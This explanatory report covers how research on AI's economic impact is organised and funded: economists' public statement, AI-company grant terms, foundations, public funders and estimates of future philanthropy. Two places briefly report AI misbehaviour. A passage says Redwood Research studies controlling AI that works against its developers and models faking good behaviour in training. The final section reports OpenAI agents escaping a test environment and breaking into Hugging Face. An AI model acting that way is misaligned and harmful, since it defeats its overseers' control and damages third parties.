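University researchers sometimes speak to Congress directly. Schor (2025), a sociologist at Boston College, argued for a 32-hour working week at a Senate hearing in October 2025. Brynjolfsson belongs to a task force on AI and the workforce whose leaders, according to SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), are two senators, a co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia and the head of a Washington think tank. But the witness lists of two House hearings earlier in 2026 suggest that this is unusual, as none of the eight witnesses was a professor. ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on AI in the Workplace* (2026) names two employment lawyers and two research fellows for February. For April, House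 Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) lists two people from advocacy groups, another lawyer and an executive of an association for heads of human resources.

### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, a large part of the economics profession tried to appeal directly to governments with a three-point statement. "We Must Act Now" says that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that the economy could then change more than it did in the Industrial Revolution, and much faster. Its signatories see a risk of large-scale job losses as well as a chance of much higher living standards. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and, at the same time, to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

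Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The first three had written the academic research agenda on transformative AI together. By July 2026 Korinek was at Anthropic and Cunningham at METR. (Lichtenberg credited the much-repeated line about "driving in the fog" to Korinek. The organisers' release gives it to Cunningham. Korinek's contribution was that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late.")

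Reports of the number of signatories differ, mostly because the list kept growing. The organisers announced more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, and *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) gives the same numbers. *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters story from the same morning, gives 15 laureates. The Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of ‘unprecedented transformation’* put the total at almost 200. The total rose quickly once others could add their names. Forbes (2026) reported close to 1,800, and Axios (2026) reported on July 15 that the list was approaching 2,000.

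Company staff were a small but prominent minority of the signatories. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* found ten people affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI, or about 8 percent of the first 200 or so. Reuters also mentioned researchers from Google. The chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as did Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The academics and former officials included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson on the right, and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Silicon Canals pointed out that signatures from people close to the AI laboratories do not commit the laboratories to anything.

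The list includes people who disagree about what is coming. Khosla had predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80 percent of jobs by 2030. Acemoglu told the Washington Post's Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he still found such forecasts for entry-level work unrealistic, but that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, and that even this would be hugely disruptive. Both men could sign because the text contains no forecast stronger than "may" or "could".

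Axios wrote that the organisers got such broad support by keeping the statement "tight and vague". The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed it but objected to its vagueness, telling Guggenheim that it was too weak because it "doesn't establish any principle that the government should seek". His own principle is that companies can choose how they design AI, and should design it to augment workers rather than replace them.

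Kurz is a little unfair to the statement. It includes a call for AI that "complements humans", which is close to what he wants. But it gives officials no way to tell a complementing product from a replacing one, and it does not specify whether government should use taxes, subsidies, competition law or its own purchasing to favour the first. Khosla and Acemoglu would probably not both have signed a statement that answered these questions.

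By contrast, John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, asked why policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu answered that the industry already has a direction, because companies that aim for artificial general intelligence are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work. Cochrane's objection is a serious argument against building new institutions straight away, but it hardly weakens the request for more research, because policymakers' ignorance would be a reason to fund it.

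### How many people do this work?

Signing a statement takes a minute, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to how many people do the research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has the best recent estimate for governance. It puts the non-technical side of AI safety at 49 organisations with the equivalent of about 500 full-time staff, up from the same author's estimate of 100 for 2022. The author checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". The total covers advocacy as well as research, so the number of researchers is lower.

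The headcount in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* could be too high or too low. A researcher at CFI, a Cambridge University centre, commented that the paper counts 25 full-time staff there, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the governance of very advanced AI. Another reader pointed to a huge social science literature on AI governance outside the listed organisations. As a cross-check, the author searched Google Scholar for people who list "AI governance" as an interest and found more than 300, up from 45 in 2022. Anyone can add that label to a profile, and the headcount is also crude, but both counts rose at least fivefold in three years, which is decent evidence of fast growth.

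Nobody seems to have counted the people who study the economics of transformative AI, but the NBER conference of September 2025 alone involved some forty economists. In the spring of 2026, some people who worry about AI risk were still saying that fewer than a dozen economists took the subject seriously, which may have been fair once but was out of date by then. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers from the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and Stanford surveyed economists and AI experts on what AI would do to the US economy.

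InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) gives the survey's main result in its headline. In June the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Economists seem just as calm about their own work. An essay from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, cites a survey by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network, in which almost 90 percent of responding fellows expected little change in how economists do and publish research. The essay adds that most of the fellows have tenure and so have little reason to expect to be disrupted.

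Economists write a lot about AI. RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a weekly selection by an economist in Vienna, listed fifteen papers on June 15 and sixteen a week later, a pace of roughly 800 a year. But the first five papers on the June 15 list are about AI as a research tool, such as how well language models classify survey answers, and the next list begins with experiments on whether people trust AI.

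More than a dozen economists are now willing to reason carefully about transformative AI, though many fewer expect it soon. The number who make it their main work is unknown. Some of those who do have moved into the companies. For example, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute.

### Where the work is done

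Most of the institutions in this section are in the United States, and most of the others are in Britain. GovAI runs its fellowship in London and Washington. "We Must Act Now" has four organisers, and only Agrawal, at the University of Toronto, works at a university outside the United States.

Nobody has measured the geographic imbalance well. *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) used a language model to sort laws and policy documents that CSET had collected, and found that most came from the United States. That finding reflects what CSET collected more than where people do research. *AI Safety Organisations*, a small independent directory from Failure First, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries but mixes companies with research groups. Counts based on English-language websites and LinkedIn also miss a good deal of work in China, Japan and continental Europe,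 so the true imbalance is probably smaller than it appears.

Some work from elsewhere reaches an English-speaking audience, often around an international event. The Global Network Initiative and a centre at National Law University Delhi commissioned *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) to map the main debates for the AI Impact Summit in India. Such a briefing helps participants follow the discussion, but it cannot replace data on Indian workers. The payroll study that strongly influenced the American debate covers employees in the United States. India's government cannot use it to determine how AI is affecting call centres in Bengaluru, where many of the jobs exist because foreign companies moved them there to save money.

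## What do AI companies offer outside researchers, and on what terms?

AI companies also support economists and policy researchers who stay at universities and think tanks. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic offer them cash, computing power, early access to models, part-time posts and sometimes information on how people use their products. All four publish some of their conditions, but the contracts are private, and the public documents often omit important terms, such as whether the company can stop a paper from being published.

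### Projects on company data

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, which opened in June 2026, has the most detailed public terms. OpenAI (2026) offered each project $25,000 for the lead researchers, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved data on the use of its products in its request for proposals. A year-long project would get $115,000 in cash. A well-known economist can raise that elsewhere, so the data is probably the main attraction.

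OpenAI chooses the projects, partly by how relevant they are to the priorities of its own economists. Those priorities are broad and include who is not benefiting from AI, and whether AI makes markets more concentrated or leaves firms dependent on one platform. OpenAI runs such a platform, so research on that last question could embarrass it. According to OpenAI's application form, applicants who match the priorities may get an interview, and whoever will handle the data may get a technical screening. The first cohort, which OpenAI named in August, has 14 projects by 19 researchers, from Yale and Berkeley to Seinan Gakuin University in Japan.

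Researchers working with OpenAI keep "independence in study design and analysis", but they sign a non-disclosure agreement, share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists, and publish through an agreed "OpenAI review path". The review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are easy to defend, since ChatGPT has about a billion users and OpenAI knows the quirks of its own records. "Appropriate context" is vaguer. A reviewer could use it to correct a misleading comparison or to surround a bad result with good news. By contrast, ADP's right to review the Stanford payroll study covers only confidential information.

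OpenAI does not say whether it can refuse publication, who keeps the data sets a project creates, or what happens to an unfinished study if either side withdraws. All the terms are provisional until both sides sign a contract. OpenAI's economists won't run the analysis for a project, which makes company co-authors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Because a memo counts as a written output, a researcher could meet every obligation without publishing.

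The terms of Anthropic's partnership with the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, are much vaguer. Anthropic gives the institute's economists access to Claude, training and online workshops. The institute's executive director said the arrangement would let them "engage directly with the data". Anthropic mentions no payment and does not specify which data the economists will see, who reads their drafts, how long the partnership lasts or how either side can leave. Economists need such terms mainly when they base a paper on Anthropic's unpublished records.

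### Grants for research

Google offers the simplest deal. Its *AI and economy researchers* introduces eight academics who each get $100,000 in unrestricted funding, dedicated computing resources and early access to new models. Google does not say who chose them, whether it will renew the awards, or whether its staff see drafts. Google's own engineers and researchers picked the winners in a similar scheme for computer scientists.

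A company can still influence what gets studied when its funding is "unrestricted". In a call for research on computer security, Microsoft described its money as a gift with no restrictions on its use, but applicants had to compete for it with a written proposal and a budget. A winner could then change the subject without breaking any rule, though Microsoft would already have chosen among the proposed subjects.

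Three of Google's eight are also in a rival's programme. Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon is an economist in residence at OpenAI, Daniel Björkegren of Columbia is in the OpenAI Exchange, and Brian Jabarian of Carnegie Mellon is a Microsoft fellow. Having a second sponsor probably makes them less dependent on any one company, but not on the industry as a whole.

Microsoft asks more of the researchers it funds. Its *AI Economy Institute Cohort 3 Open Call* offered $75,000 plus travel for work on "frontier firms", meaning companies that adopt AI on a large scale. In return, fellows join fortnightly online workshops, meet Microsoft's experts in person, write a chapter for a trade book and submit a paper to an open-access journal. Academic and industry experts review the proposals, giving equal weight to scientific strength, feasibility, practical usefulness and the applicant's record of getting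 things done. The previous call gave a fifth of the marks to fit with the institute's mission.

Microsoft promises that fellows work independently and that their conclusions are their own. Microsoft's *About Us* describes the institute as the company's "flagship think tank", whose work informs Microsoft's strategy and its dealings with policymakers. A fellow may therefore write whatever the evidence supports while Microsoft chooses which results to present to policymakers. Microsoft does not specify who owns a project's data or whether drafts need its approval.

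Microsoft deserves credit for its choice of fellows, which includes projects that a company seeking only flattering research would not have picked. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* lists 23 people, including Ilan Strauss, co-director of the AI Disclosures Project, one of the critical institutes. Microsoft's *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* gives his topic as "Unfulfilled Promises?", on economic limits to the spread of AI. Two other fellows are studying competition and lock-in in the market for running AI models, where Microsoft is a seller.

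Fellows may have reasons to stay on good terms with Microsoft, though. Its call for the second cohort, *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*, mentioned possible commissioned studies and consulting afterwards. Three members of that cohort are back in the third. The same call asked what findings about teachers' work could contribute to new products.

Anthropic has moved from small grants to very large ones. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* reported that an in-house team of economists planned to give 20 to 50 awards of up to $50,000 each. Anthropic also offered $5,000 in Claude credits and advice on analysing its data, and asked for findings within six months. The scheme is now closed to applications.

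Its successor is the $200 million fund that Anthropic announced in June. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, noted that few details were available then. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) gave many of the missing details in July. Most projects will cost $5 million to $30 million, so the fund could support roughly seven to forty. Only institutions can apply, and projects below $1 million don't qualify, partly because Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants.

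Money on this scale can pay for research that few academics could otherwise attempt. One suggestion is a "fire drill" in which a whole US state rapidly expands its retraining programmes to test how well they cope with a sudden wave of job seekers. Many of the projects would test policies that Anthropic itself has proposed, but these include taxes on computing power and AI use, which Anthropic would presumably have to pay. Lone economists with good ideas that cost $40,000 lose out from the change. Anthropic has not named the people who will choose the projects, and it is unclear from the agenda whether Anthropic staff will review results. Anthropic does ask grantees to share what they learn publicly at key milestones.

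More funding may come from a new Anthropic fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund could make large donations or pay people directly, and Anthropic will own it outright.

AI companies have set clearer terms for some grants. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), which offers $5 million, requires applicants to disclose conflicts of interest and favours projects whose results people could trust even if they made AI companies look bad. But an internal panel and its advisers choose the winners, the company rather than the OpenAI Foundation pays, and grantees must report to OpenAI but need not publish. Anthropic goes further in its $5 million programme on users' wellbeing, where grantees "work fully independently" and must release their tests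 as open source.

### Advisers, visitors and part-time staff

Some outside researchers also hold positions at AI companies. OpenAI's economists in residence, Annie Liang of Northwestern, Prasanna Tambe of Wharton and Collis, keep their university posts. OpenAI also takes doctoral students from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School as visiting researchers. It does not publish their pay or the rules for their papers. The students' independence is the greater concern, because they will soon be looking for jobs and OpenAI is a possible employer. Anthropic runs a funded four-month fellowship in which its staff mentor fellows working on its institute's own research questions.

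The MIT economist David Autor has a three-year visiting fellowship with Google, where he works with the company's teams on AI and the workforce. Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* lists *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* among the latest research "from Google and collaborators". This is apparently the paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson that Mark Muro cited to the Senate. The paper urges companies to design AI that makes workers more valuable. Google would hardly have needed to prompt that argument, but a senator who read Muro's testimony would have wanted to know about the fellowship.

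Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council had ten members by May 2025, three of them from the University of Chicago. They advise on the research agenda for the Anthropic Economic Index, so the academics are meant to influence the company. Anthropic did not announce their pay, their length of service or whether they may criticise the company in public. Anton Korinek, a founding member, joined the staff within a year. This is the clearest public example of an adviser becoming an employee, though it is not evidence that he wrote anything differently beforehand. Tyler Cowen, another member, chairs the Mercatus Center, where Liya Palagashvili works. This remote tie is no reason to doubt her Senate testimony.

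### Think tanks of the left and right

OpenAI announced 14 grants for policy ideas in August 2026, having chosen the winners from more than 400 applicants. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the winners share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. The projects last six months and follow from an April 2026 paper in which OpenAI set out its own policy ideas and promised to help others test and challenge them.

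Google's Digital Futures Fund is much larger. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced another $15 million, bringing the total since 2023 to over $35 million. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, set three themes: work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance.

Between them, the two companies have funded organisations of most political colours:

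- On the right, OpenAI supports the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Tax Foundation and the Abundance Institute. Google has supported American Compass and the R Street Institute.
- Nearer the centre or on the left, OpenAI supports the Progressive Policy Institute. Google has supported Brookings, the Urban Institute and the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. The Urban Institute is also a partner in AEI's OpenAI project.
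- Google's security grantees include CSIS, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for a New American Security. OpenAI's include the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Council on Strategic Risks. Both have funded the Institute for Security and Technology.
- In Europe, OpenAI supports the Centre for European Policy Studies, two of whose researchers are also Microsoft fellows, and the European Centre for International Political Economy.

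Google named its first ten grantees in *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*. One of them, CSIS, is also in the 2026 round. Google also pays for fellows to work at policy groups through its Public Policy Fellowship. The hosts listed in Google's *Summer 2026 U.S. Host Organizations* range from Public Knowledge to TechFreedom.

This breadth is decent evidence that neither company is paying to promote one party's programme. It can also produce useful work. AEI and the Urban Institute plan to agree on which signs of job market disruption should trigger which policies, and an answer both accept would be more useful to Congress than two rival reports.

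But whether a think tank leans left or right matters less to an AI company than whether it accepts that the companies will keep building as fast as they can. Two think tanks can disagree about unemployment benefits and both accept this. Breaking up large technology firms, making developers strictly liable for harm or halting development would hurt OpenAI and Google far more, and none of OpenAI's 14 summaries proposes to study any of these. Two involve a "Right to AI", which would probably bring OpenAI more customers. AI Now and Data & Society are not among the 14 or Google's first ten, although they may never have applied and might have refused. Having grantees across the political spectrum also gives a company contacts in whichever party controls Congress, whether or not it planned this.

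### The terms side by side

The table lists the public terms under the five kinds of dependence. "Not stated" means that the company's announcement or call for proposals does not specify the term.

| Programme | Money | Data | Future employment | Permission to publish | Choice of topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | OpenAI's, under a non-disclosure agreement | Not stated | OpenAI reviews; veto not stated | Researcher proposes; OpenAI favours its priorities |
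| OpenAI Economists in Residence | Not stated | Not stated | Already part-time on the team | Not stated | Economists lead their own work |
| OpenAI policy grants | $1 million and up to $1 million in credits across 14 projects | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Grantee proposes within OpenAI's two themes |
| Google AI economy researchers | $100,000 each, unrestricted, plus computing | Early model access; usage data not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Free once Google has made the award |
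| Google Digital Futures Fund | Over $35 million in all | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Google.org sets three themes |
| Microsoft AI Economy Institute | $75,000 plus travel | Ownership not stated | Earlier call mentioned possible consulting | Independence promised; approval of drafts not stated | Researcher proposes within Microsoft's theme |
| Anthropic and the Becker Friedman Institute | Claude access and training; no cash mentioned | Some access to Anthropic's; terms not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Three broad questions suggested |
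| Anthropic Economic Advisory Council | Not stated | Not stated | One member later joined the staff | Not stated | Members advise on Anthropic's agenda |
| Anthropic Economic Futures Research Fund | Mostly $5–30 million a project | Not stated | Not stated | Early public sharing wanted; review not stated | Five priorities; other ideas welcome |

The public terms of these nine programmes don't rule out company co-authors or cover what happens if a relationship ends early. Companies sometimes share selection with outside organisations. The London School of Economics and Anthropic ran a joint call for policy proposals. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, initially managed the AI Safety Fund, which pools over $10 million from all four companies and several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

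### Unrestricted money or exclusive data

Björkegren has both Google's unrestricted grant and a place in OpenAI's Exchange. The two awards make a good comparison, though nothing suggests a problem in his case.

A researcher with the Google grant can change topics, choose the data and publish without any stated review. Google's remaining power is to decide who gets the next grant. If a company quietly stopped supporting people whose results it disliked, each decision would look ordinary, because many researchers never get a second award. Only someone who knew all the candidates and their findings could spot the pattern.

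A joint project on OpenAI's data can produce evidence that nobody else has, for example on which tasks people hand over to ChatGPT as the models improve. But the researcher needs OpenAI to agree to the project, cooperate throughout the analysis and review the work at the end. Other economists cannot check the result unless OpenAI gives them access to the data. This gives the company more power over any single paper than Google has over its grantees. A dispute about a finding would also leave more records, including a draft, a contract and probably some emails, from which a university or a journalist could later work out what happened.

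The better arrangement depends on the research question. Researchers studying how workers use ChatGPT may need a joint project. Those studying whether AI companies have too much market power can work from prices, court records and company filings, and would do better with funding that doesn't require review of the work. Under either arrangement, a tenured professor can manage without a second $100,000, but this would be much harder for a research group that used the first to hire two assistants.

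## How do foundations and governments pay for the rest?

A researcher who doesn't want money from an AI company can apply to a foundation or a public research council. These funders don't sell AI, but several of the foundations get their money from technology fortunes, and the richest one's assets are almost entirely a stake in OpenAI.

### From a fortune to a grant

Jeffrey Bradach, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, divides giving by the very rich into two steps. The donor first makes a binding commitment, for example by moving shares into a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later). Then somebody decides who gets the money. Most of the delay comes at this second step, after American donors have already got their tax deduction.

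Some donors keep the second decision to themselves. Bradach writes that even those with professional staff often insist on approving every grant. Others hand the decision to an organisation like Coefficient Giving, which employs specialists to choose grants. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, explained the attraction in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate in July 2026 with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, to spend the money in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, and they can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through Coefficient gets them all three. It also leaves a small number of programme staff to decide what many fortunes pay for. (Coefficient funds Asterisk, which discloses this.)

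The later steps are easiest to follow at Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy. Its *AI at Work* programme offers early-career economists and other social scientists, including graduate students, up to $200,000 for experiments on what AI tools do in real workplaces. The 2026 round prioritises research on how displaced workers adjust and whether AI makes scientists more productive. Four economists and J-PAL, a research network known for trials of anti-poverty programmes, helped shape that agenda and now help identify promising applicants.

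This is a sensible way to find good proposals, because a foundation's staff can't know every talented graduate student. It also produced a varied list of 18 projects in 2025, including trials in Kenya, Sierra Leone and South Africa, which few of the best-known studies of AI and jobs cover. But one of the four economists is Erik Brynjolfsson, who had already helped to set the field's research agenda. A young economist who thinks the field is asking the wrong questions may have to persuade some of the same people at several funders, though Schmidt Sciences considers proposals outside its priorities case by case.

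Funders use their discretion again when a grant ends. Reich criticised funders who demand measurable results within a year and refuse a second grant if the results are poor. Berger described a different approach, "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1 percent of grants produce most of the value. Coefficient's staff look for those successes and examine them much as a journalist would, rather than checking whether every project delivered what it promised. Researchers with odd ideas probably do better under this system. It also gives staff more room for judgement, so a researcher who loses funding has less to cite in an appeal.

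### The private funders

Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Most of the $7 billion it has given so far came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of the $2 billion is a one-off increase for global health charities, and the rest has to cover AI as well as other causes, such as animal welfare.

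The $36.6 million grant in that headline went to Redwood Research in November 2025 for technical safety. Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers, and how a model might fake good behaviour during training. The same money would pay for more than 180 of Schmidt Sciences' largest workplace grants. Berger told Smith that Coefficient went into AI safety because it saw a low probability of an enormous outcome, at a time when the subject seemed weird to other donors. Labour economics was already an established subject with university departments and statistical agencies, so a funder that looks for neglected problems had less reason to fund it.

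The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about 26 percent of it. According to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. After OpenAI's restructuring, it ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It awarded only about $41 million in grants that year. Its giving has since accelerated. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) ("OpenAI Foundation becomes the largest US charity by assets") reports $1 billion in approved commitments over the past eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid.

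An initial $250 million will go to work on jobs and economic security. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, set out three areas:

- Understanding the shift, which means independent measurement and forecasting. They want something like the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for the AI economy, in many countries, and better evidence on whether AI's gains go to workers, consumers, firms or owners of capital.
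- Supporting the transition, through help for people between jobs, such as easier access to unemployment insurance, and through stronger public institutions.
- Building economic security, which includes testing new taxes on capital or windfall profits, public wealth funds, and ways to give people a lasting share of economic growth.

Only part of this money is for research, and some will pay for the foundation's own team. Zaremba is also a co-founder of OpenAI. The agenda even includes a windfall tax on AI profits, which could reduce the value of the foundation's own assets. It omits competition policy, though a researcher could address that under the question of who captures the gains.

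Two other OpenAI Foundation programmes mostly pay people to use AI, so they should not count towards the budget for analysing its effects, though they may do a lot of good. One gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits, which *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes as exploring how AI could help the people they serve. The other is a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services with AI. Fortune (2026) traces some of the interest in communities to an advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and urged OpenAI to put much more money into its nonprofit.

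The older and smaller funders pay for research that needs neither AI companies' data nor much money. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Equitable Growth announces funding for research on the impact of AI* lists five projects by 12 scholars. In one, two professors will read the terms and conditions of more than 100 generative AI firms to see whether customers sign away the right to bring competition claims or to build rival products. Another adds three rounds over three years to the Real-Time Population Survey, the first nationally representative survey of generative AI use in US workplaces, with the Russell Sage Foundation sharing the cost. A survey like this covers people who use several companies' products or none, whom no single company can identify from its own records.

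A former head of General Motors endowed the Sloan Foundation, which helps fund the NBER. Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, belongs to a coalition called Humanity AI. In September Humanity AI (2026) invited US nonprofits to apply for a share of $10 million for projects on three subjects, including labour and the economy. Communities must lead the projects, which may challenge AI as well as build it, so more of the money will probably go to organising than to measuring AI's effects.

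Nobody seems to have published comparable funding totals for work on technical safety and on AI's economic and social effects. The Redwood grant suggests that technical work has received much larger grants, and it needs expensive computing and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million and Anthropic's $200 million fund could narrow or even reverse the gap, in which case most of the new money for studying AI's economic effects would come from wealth that AI created.

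### Public money

Britain's main public funder of this research is the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), part of the national funding body UKRI. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence in the economy and society* lists subjects that few private funders cover together, from crime and schools to world politics and personal life. The council supports the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre, which studies how technology changes employment, and the Productivity Institute, which studies how firms adopt AI. It also pays for secure access to large datasets, which other researchers can keep using after a project ends.

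In the council's "responsive mode", academics propose their own topics and other academics review the proposals. The council can still encourage applications on particular subjects through a "highlight notice", and it currently has one on AI for social science. This process makes researchers less dependent on one donor's preferences, but it is slow and tends to favour people with established records.

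The European Union pays for much of its research through Horizon Europe, which runs until the end of 2027. Some of its calls for proposals specify the project in detail, while the European Research Council, which is part of the programme, lets researchers choose their own questions. In 2025 the European Commission proposed nearly doubling the budget for the next programme.

In 2025, the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants, including some for research on misinformation, one of the social effects people worry about with AI. The White House also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half, but Congress refused most of the cut. Researchers with public funding therefore don't depend on AI companies or AI donors, but they are still exposed to politics. That exposure matters most for research on how governments themselves use AI.

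### How much new money is coming?

The figure most people quote comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She added up three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion. For Anthropic's seven founders, who pledged to give away 80 percent, she counted about $90 billion, based on a 13 percent stake in a company worth $900 billion. For Anthropic's employees, she counted $60 billion, up from an estimate of $20–40 billion in donor-advised funds made when the company was worth $350 billion.

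That makes $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that donors would like to spend 10 percent of it a year, or $37 billion, because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. If both companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15 percent, the annual figure would be over $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

In the Asterisk debate, Reich objected that giving by the wealthy has stayed at around 1 to 1.5 percent a year, despite very public campaigns to raise it. At those rates, Ransohoff's $37 billion would fall to between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion.

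| Pool | Ransohoff's estimate | At 10% a year | At 1–1.5% a year | Who holds the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $22 billion | $2.2–3.3 billion | A charity |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $9 billion | $0.9–1.4 billion | The founders, who have pledged it |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | $6 billion | $0.6–0.9 billion | Mostly donor-advised funds, on her assumption |
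| Total | $370 billion | $37 billion | $3.7–5.6 billion | |

But Ransohoff's 10 percent is a share of money that donors have already set aside for charity, while the low rate is a share of everything rich people own, most of which they may never give away. Bradach's organisation, the nonprofit adviser Bridgespan, found that American families with more than $500 million gave about 1.2 percent of their assets in 2017 and almost exactly the same in 2023. That figure makes little sense for the OpenAI Foundation, which is already a charity and can't keep its money for private use.

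A fairer estimate gives each pool its own rate. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5 percent, the legal minimum for a private foundation, it would spend $11 billion a year. (It is a public charity, which has no such minimum, but Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation.) Employees' donor-advised funds would add $12 billion at the usual 20 percent. Ransohoff's figures put the founders' whole stake at $117 billion, and 1.2 percent of that is $1.4 billion. The total is about $24 billion, or $15 billion if the employees' funds paid out only 5 percent. That could happen because donor-advised funds have no required payout, and Reich warned that some accounts can pay out nothing for years even when the average is high.

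So far the OpenAI Foundation is well below any of these rates. Its $1 billion in commitments over eight months is about 0.6 percent of its assets at the end of 2025. That is far below $22 billion a year, though it is weak evidence of the foundation's long-term rate because it was still hiring staff in that period. The founders, however, may give much faster than other rich families. Reich pointed out that people who expect AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years have good reason to spend their money before then.

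Most of the new money will go to causes such as disease research and global health. If 1 percent went to analysis of AI's economic and social effects, the field would receive $370 million a year under Ransohoff's estimate, about $240 million under the mixed estimate and $37 million under the lowest. Even $37 million would pay for 185 of Schmidt Sciences' largest grants every year.

### Does scrutiny of AI depend on AI valuations?

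In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on its premises. TNW pointed out that a grant had paid for part of the closest thing to an independent audit of the incident, and argued that such scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". On that view, a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for checking AI just when the need for checks grew.

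TNW is right that the investigation depended on philanthropy, but the money behind Redwood's grant came mostly from Facebook shares. That money isn't fully independent of AI, since Meta builds it too. TNW's claim about the source of the money is therefore a forecast about the next wave of donors, whose wealth is in OpenAI and Anthropic.

That wealth is volatile. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives Anthropic's valuation as $380 billion in mid-February 2026. Three months later, Ransohoff used a valuation of $900 billion. At the February valuation, her formula would have put the founders' pool at about $40 billion instead of $90 billion.

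A stock market listing would let donors turn much of this into cash. Anthropic (2026) filed to go public on October 26 without setting a price or a number of shares, and OpenAI's listing is expected in 2027. AI shares then fell, and on November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so there was no stock price from which to measure any loss to future donors. The fall could still delay a listing or lower its price. Some of the money is available without a listing, because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February.

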